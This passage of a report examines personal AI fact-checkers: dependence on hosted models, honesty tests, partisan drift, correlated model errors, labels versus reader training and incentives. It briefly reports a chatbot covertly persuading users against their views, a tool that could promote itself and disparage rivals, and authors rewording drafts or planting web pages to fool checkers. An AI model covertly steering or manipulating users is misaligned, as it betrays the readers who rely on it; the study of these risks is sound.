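Most small developers would build a personal checker on a model that a large company hosts. The reader might then choose her sources, the tone of the replies and how sure the checker must be before it interrupts her. But *AI Agents and the Law* describes a published "chain of command" under which a model follows the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. This order can protect the public, for example if a user asks for help with a deceptive post, but it also means that hidden instructions can override the reader's. xAI's changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 altered its political answers without users changing any settings.

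The company can also change the model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. Its successor, Carbon, came out two weeks after Argon opened to paying users and had a rate of 11%, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. A checker that switched to Carbon would have hallucinated more often even if its own code stayed the same. The rate also depends on the operator's settings. Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 4% for Carbon at medium effort. Operators choose the effort level partly by cost, and the reader may never learn which level they chose.

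Kapoor and colleagues consider hosted models too risky to build agent advocates on, because a company that supports these agents today could change its strategy or decide to compete with them.

### Open weights and public tests

Open-weight models would reduce this dependence. A developer could keep using a version that had tested well, and a group that trusted neither the developer nor the model's maker could run the same version itself. Readers could then choose who runs their tool, even if few ran a model themselves.

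People who run an open model themselves would still depend on whoever trained it. Kapoor and colleagues note that Chinese companies are among the leaders in open models and must follow their government's censorship rules. Users have found ways around the censorship, but these may not always work. The licences of American models may forbid uses that draw revenue away from their makers. Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund public models and the computing power to run them, because they expect good assistants to be too demanding for personal devices for some time. A model that is no longer updated also keeps its mistakes, and its knowledge goes out of date, so it needs a good search tool, which may belong to another company.

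Public tests would help users of both hosted and open models. In December 2025 Forethought proposed a set of tests for honesty in AI systems. One would describe the same situation twice, changing only which company or political side it benefited, to see whether the model favoured its maker. Another would change only the opinion the user seemed to hold. For a fact-checker, this could mean asking about the flu post as a worried parent and then as a paediatrician, and counting how often the verdict changed. Other tests would compare the model's stated confidence with how often it was right, or check every claim a careful reader could take from its answer.

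A test's scoring affects what companies build. Suppose a model has the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would get one in ten of the others right by guessing. If only correct answers count, guessing raises its score from 60 to 64. Artificial Analysis also rewards models for not guessing. Its main index gives up to 10 points for accuracy on this test and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The model would earn 11 of the 15 points by declining the other 40 questions and 6.4 by guessing at all of them. The penalty doesn't decide the overall ranking, though. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the index in November despite a 59% hallucination rate.

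Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives could specialise in testing such tools, which may cost less than building them. It also warns of "trust lock-in", in which an early tool wins people's trust, recommends itself and talks down better rivals. It describes this as the central danger for tools that track misinformation. Public tests would let a new tool show that it was better, and an audit trail would help settle disputes about which tools deserved trust.

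Forethought is less sure what to do about questions that have no reliable answer to test against. On these, a tool could steer its users away from the truth undetected. Ordinary factual claims can be tested, but a test of GPT-6.2 doesn't cover an app that adds its own hidden instructions, list of sources and memory of the user. Testers would have to examine the finished app, posing as different kinds of reader, and repeat the test whenever the app or its underlying model changed.

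## Effects on what a society knows in common

Tests of a single checker can't show what happens when a whole society relies on such tools. If readers choose checkers that share their politics, opposing groups may stop agreeing on basic facts. In experiments, most people choose a checker from their own side, but they also accept corrections from the other side. If the checkers run on similar models, everyone may believe the same mistakes. Leading models share mistakes far more often than they would by chance, so asking several of them protects readers less than it seems to.

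### Do people choose checkers that agree with them?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways people lose touch with other views. In an epistemic bubble, they don't hear those views, perhaps because all their friends read the same things. In an echo chamber, they may hear other views but have learned to distrust the people who hold them. Showing people the missing evidence can break up an epistemic bubble, but in an echo chamber it may have no effect or even strengthen the group's beliefs, because members expect outsiders to lie.

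A mother who half believes a false post about the flu vaccine is in a bubble if she has never come across the correction. If her friends have convinced her that paediatricians take money to hide vaccine injuries, she is in an echo chamber, and a paediatrician's correction will look to her like more proof. User-controlled tools could create a bubble by filtering out corrections, or help to build an echo chamber by labelling every health agency as corrupt.

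In a study by He and colleagues, 293 Americans chose between two chatbots for checking information after seeing some of the news outlets each would search. One used outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 88.8% of liberals, 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives. More conservatives might have chosen the right-leaning one if its list had left out Breitbart.

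People's choice of AI system can follow party lines even when they are paid for accuracy. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged the output of four AI systems and then picked one to use. Republicans were more likely to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was about 20 percentage points in a task that paid for accuracy, and 71% of people returned to a model they had preferred before.

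So far, the choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning AI fact-checker has usually made no difference to the verdict. He and colleagues told a chatbot of each kind to cite a fact-checking site whenever possible. The left-leaning one gave the correct verdict on about 90% of headlines and the right-leaning one on 80% to 91%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true.

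People also accept corrections from political opponents. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports an experiment with 216 people on warnings from openly partisan fact-checkers. False stories received an average accuracy rating of 3.31 without a warning, 2.34 with a warning from the reader's own side, and 2.31 with one from the other side. Ratings of true stories did not change significantly. *Misinformation and polarization in a high-choice media environment* reports two experiments with 1,117 people, in which fact-checks reduced agreement even with false claims that suited the reader's politics.

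These results suggest that most participants were closer to a bubble than to an echo chamber, since they preferred agreeable sources but listened to others. But the researchers showed them the opposing correction, and a reader who picks her own checker may never see one. People who join paid surveys also probably include few who distrust all outsiders.

### Models that drift towards their users

Checkers that agree today could come to disagree, because companies refine their models using feedback from users. If Republicans mostly rate one company's answers and Democrats another's, each model may move towards its own audience and attract more of it. Törnberg and colleagues tested part of this process by training two copies of each model they studied on simulated feedback. The simulated users were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. Both copies then answered 160 new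 survey questions on which the parties differ strongly. The copies disagreed on 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model. Lighter training reduced this to 3% or 4% for the two models tested with it.

The survey questions mostly concern opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that the copies would disagree about whether a claim is true. The simulated audiences were also more lopsided than any real audience is known to be. The experiment shows that the drift can happen, but it doesn't measure how much is happening.

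Mixing the feedback largely prevents the drift. In a small test, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. A company can do this for its own users, but if the two parties use different companies, those companies would have to cooperate. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences count.

There is some evidence that people don't want a partisan assistant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning bias in popular models, and that more users trusted the answers when researchers prompted the models to be neutral. *AI's Political Architecture* likewise reports that users of both parties did not seem to want a flattering AI that kept them in an echo chamber. It also reports that Americans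 judged Grok's answers the most left-wing of all the models released by late summer 2025. Republicans who choose Grok may therefore be relying on its owner's reputation rather than its answers.

### Five checkers, one mistake

He and colleagues built two chatbots with different sources and opposite politics, but both ran on GPT 5.1, so a reader who consulted both for balance would have received answers from the same model.

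Suppose that five checkers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, and that a reader goes with the majority. Exactly three checkers are right 20.5% of the time, exactly four 41.0%, and all five 32.8%, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved more generally in 1785 that if voters are independent and better than chance, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right.

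If five checkers that are each right 80% of the time all run the same model and give the same answers, together they are still right only 80% of the time. The reader also loses the warning that disagreement between checkers would give. Five independent checkers would all be wrong on about one claim in 3,000, while five copies would all be wrong on one in five.

Different AI models share some of their errors, but not all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes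 but have more of the remaining ones in common.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth depends on its size *k* and on the average correlation *r* between its members' errors:

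effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because people often disagree about such sentences. The panel was still right on 90.9% of the pairs on which it was unanimous.

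No voting method can produce a right answer that none of the models gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). This was about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the overlap between pairs of models. Newer models can probably solve some of those problems, but Kim's results give little reason to expect that their remaining failures will overlap less.

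### Does a second company help?

A careful reader might ask a second model made by a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps less than it should. If two checkers each wrongly accept a share *p* of false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

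If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. The measured correlation between models averaged 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across different families. At those correlations, 9.8% of false claims would get past two checkers from the same family, and 8.2% would get past two from different families. Halving each checker's error rate while staying within one family would reduce the share to 4.2%, a much larger improvement than switching to different families.

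The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was smaller still. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% by one method and 8.4% by another when they came from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues obtained these figures from classifiers they trained on the internal activity of 15 open-weight models, not from the models' written answers.

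All these tests used fixed questions, but a checker on a live platform also searches the web. Searching can make models differ more, as Grok and Perplexity do on X, but it can also lead them to repeat the same mistake from the same page. A reader who sees two checkers disagree knows to look further, but when they agree, the reader can't tell whether they found separate evidence.

Models can share a political slant as well as factual errors. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports that the default answers of every model it tested except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, though the lean varied by issue. Averaging the models' answers wouldn't cancel a slant that most of them share.

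A widely used model also gives its owner a way to influence many people at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this with a chatbot that argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation allowed it. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations. The researchers explain that the chatbot had trouble both getting its message across and getting people to accept it.

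People bring a fact-checker the claims they want judged, so it doesn't have the first problem. In experiments by He and colleagues, trust in a true headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale when chatbots wrongly called it false. The persuasion experiment is therefore reassuring about general chatbots, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an owner slanting a popular checker's verdicts.

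### Who uses the tools

A platform's label can reach everyone who sees a post, while a private tool helps only the people who set it up. The size of this advantage depends on how many posts get labels. In the experiments that Martel and Rand pooled, labels cut belief in false content by 27.6%. In Mantzarlis's check of X, notes appeared on 20.5% of false posts. Labels with that effect and coverage would reduce belief in false posts by about 6% overall, and by less if they often came late. A private checker that never failed would match this if 6% of readers used it. At the 3.0% coverage that Mantzarlis found on Instagram, fewer than 1% of readers would need to use it.

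This comparison favors the private checker because it assumes that the checker's users would otherwise believe false posts as often as everyone else. Like NewsGuard's subscribers, they are probably more careful than average.

Most people leave settings alone, as many Bluesky users do with the default feeds. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, tested prompts that encouraged people on a simulated platform to check their settings for sensitive content. According to Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users*, 23% did so when the prompt stressed how easy it was, and 17% when it stressed a sense of control. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds* concludes that a platform's design can strongly affect which settings people choose, and that most users don't seem to have strong preferences about getting them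 right. The settings in these trials controlled distressing material, not false claims, but readers would probably be just as indifferent to a tool that required them to choose a standard, so whoever picked the default would pick the standard for most of them.

Chatbots don't require people to install anything, and more than a billion people use them. But unlike a note under a post, they help only readers who already doubt the post enough to ask about it.

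### Training readers compared with labelling posts

A third approach is to teach people to spot false posts themselves. Ofcom's *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026) compared training with labels in an experiment with 6,000 UK adults in March 2025. Participants saw 15 posts on a simulated feed, ten true and five false. They judged each post true or false and rated their confidence from 50 to 100. A right answer scored the stated confidence and a wrong answer scored 100 minus that number, so someone who was 90% sure scored 90 if right and 10 if wrong.

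Some participants first took a short quiz that gave instant feedback and tips on spotting false posts, and some of these also saw a reminder halfway through the feed. Others saw labels on the false posts: a warning attributed to independent fact-checkers, a warning attributed to AI, or a note from "community members" with an explanation. The 12 groups also included combinations of these and a group that received no help.

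The experiment ran in five rounds. After each of the first four, Ofcom assigned more of the next participants to the groups that were doing best. The final round compared the leading group with the group that had no help. The table shows the main results from the first four rounds.

| Help given | Average score | False posts identified | True posts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 82.0% | 68.2% |
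| Crowd note | 66.5 | 82.8% | 69.2% |
| Fact-checker label | 68.0 | 88.9% | 68.5% |
| AI label | 68.7 | 92.3% | 66.8% |
| Quiz and reminder | 69.0 | 93.3% | 65.7% |
| Quiz | 70.0 | 93.5% | 67.7% |
| Quiz, reminder and fact-checker label | 70.8 | 95.7% | 66.3% |

The quiz alone did better than any label alone, even though only the labels gave participants the answer. Combining the quiz and reminder with the fact-checker label did best, and beat no help by 4.9 points in the final round. But Ofcom put the probability that this combination was really the best of the 12 at just under 50%, and the quiz alone scored less than a point lower.

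Crowd notes made no significant difference. This is a weak test of Community Notes, because the crowd notes had not passed any bridging rule and said only that the information "might be fake", while the other two labels said it was fake.

The labels were better than any real system's, since they marked every false post and no true ones. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and took the quiz just before the test. Ofcom warns that the effect of training may fade and that other posts could give different results.

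The effect also depends on the share of posts that are false. In the final round, the best combination raised the share of false posts that people identified from 83.2% to 95.5%, but the share of true posts they identified fell from 67.3% to 65.9%. That drop was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. If the drop is real, people using the combination would judge fewer posts correctly overall whenever less than about 11% of posts are false, because the small loss on true posts would outweigh the gain on false ones. A third of the posts in Ofcom's feed were false, a higher rate than any Science Feedback measured.

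A quiz can help readers judge posts that nobody has labelled, which are nearly all posts on most platforms. A platform could also show it to everyone, which would avoid the unequal uptake of tools that people have to install. But readers don't control the standard, because whoever writes the quiz decides what counts as a warning sign.

### Would cheap checking reward honesty?

Designs such as Forethought's trackers for public figures might benefit even people who never use them. If anyone could easily check what a politician or company said, politicians and companies might no longer gain from lying, and public debate might improve.

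Suppose a false claim gains a speaker *G*, and being marked false costs *C* if the audience sees the mark and holds it against the speaker. Let *q* be the share of the audience that does so. As before, *s* is the share of false claims the checker flags, and *f* the share of true claims it flags by mistake. Honest speakers also get flagged sometimes, so only the difference between the two rates rewards honesty. Lying stops paying when

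*q* × (*s* − *f*) × *C* > *G*

If a checker flags 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and the whole audience notices and cares, the penalty for being flagged has to be only 1.25 times the gain from making a false claim to deter people from making one. If only a tenth of the audience notices and cares, the penalty has to be 12.5 times the gain. Easier checking increases the number of claims that get checked, but it doesn't make anyone care about the result.

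The supporters a politician depends on may care least about whether that politician's claims are checked. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021), in *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, offered US Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and found little demand for fact-checking when the stories came from an outlet that shared their politics. Ofcom's research review cites the same team for evidence that demand is higher when the outlet is on the other side. If people mainly want their opponents checked, a false claim will do the most damage to a speaker's reputation among people who would never have supported them. Supporters in an echo chamber may even treat a label marking the claim as false as a sign that the speaker is telling the truth.

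Checking gives writers a stronger incentive to be accurate when their readers could lose money or reputation by being wrong, such as investors reading a company's forecast or an editor reading a reporter's draft. It also prevents honest mistakes when writers check their own work before publishing, whether or not readers check it too.

Some people would learn to word misleading posts so that they pass the checker. Whoever wrote the flu post could say "40% of children in hospital with flu had had the new vaccine", which is true and would still frighten parents. They could also turn the original claim into a question, which would leave no claim to check, or attribute it to "worried parents", which would make it a true report of what other people believe. A checker that judges only the literal words would pass all three.

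Authors could also test drafts on the checker and reword them until one passed, much as X's Community Writer screens its own notes. If most readers used the same model, a deceptive author would need to fool only that one. Using several different models would make this harder, but because models share errors, a draft that fools one is more likely to fool the others. An author could also publish web pages for the checker's searches to find.

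Writing to satisfy a checker can improve an article, because a good checker rewards added sources and corrected figures. Whether it does depends on how closely the checker's rules track the truth. The same applies to the websites that changed their practices after NewsGuard contacted them.

As with Bluesky's feeds, publishing the rules would also help people get around them. Judging statements again months later, when better evidence exists, would partly solve this, because an author can test a draft against today's checker but not against records that nobody has published yet.
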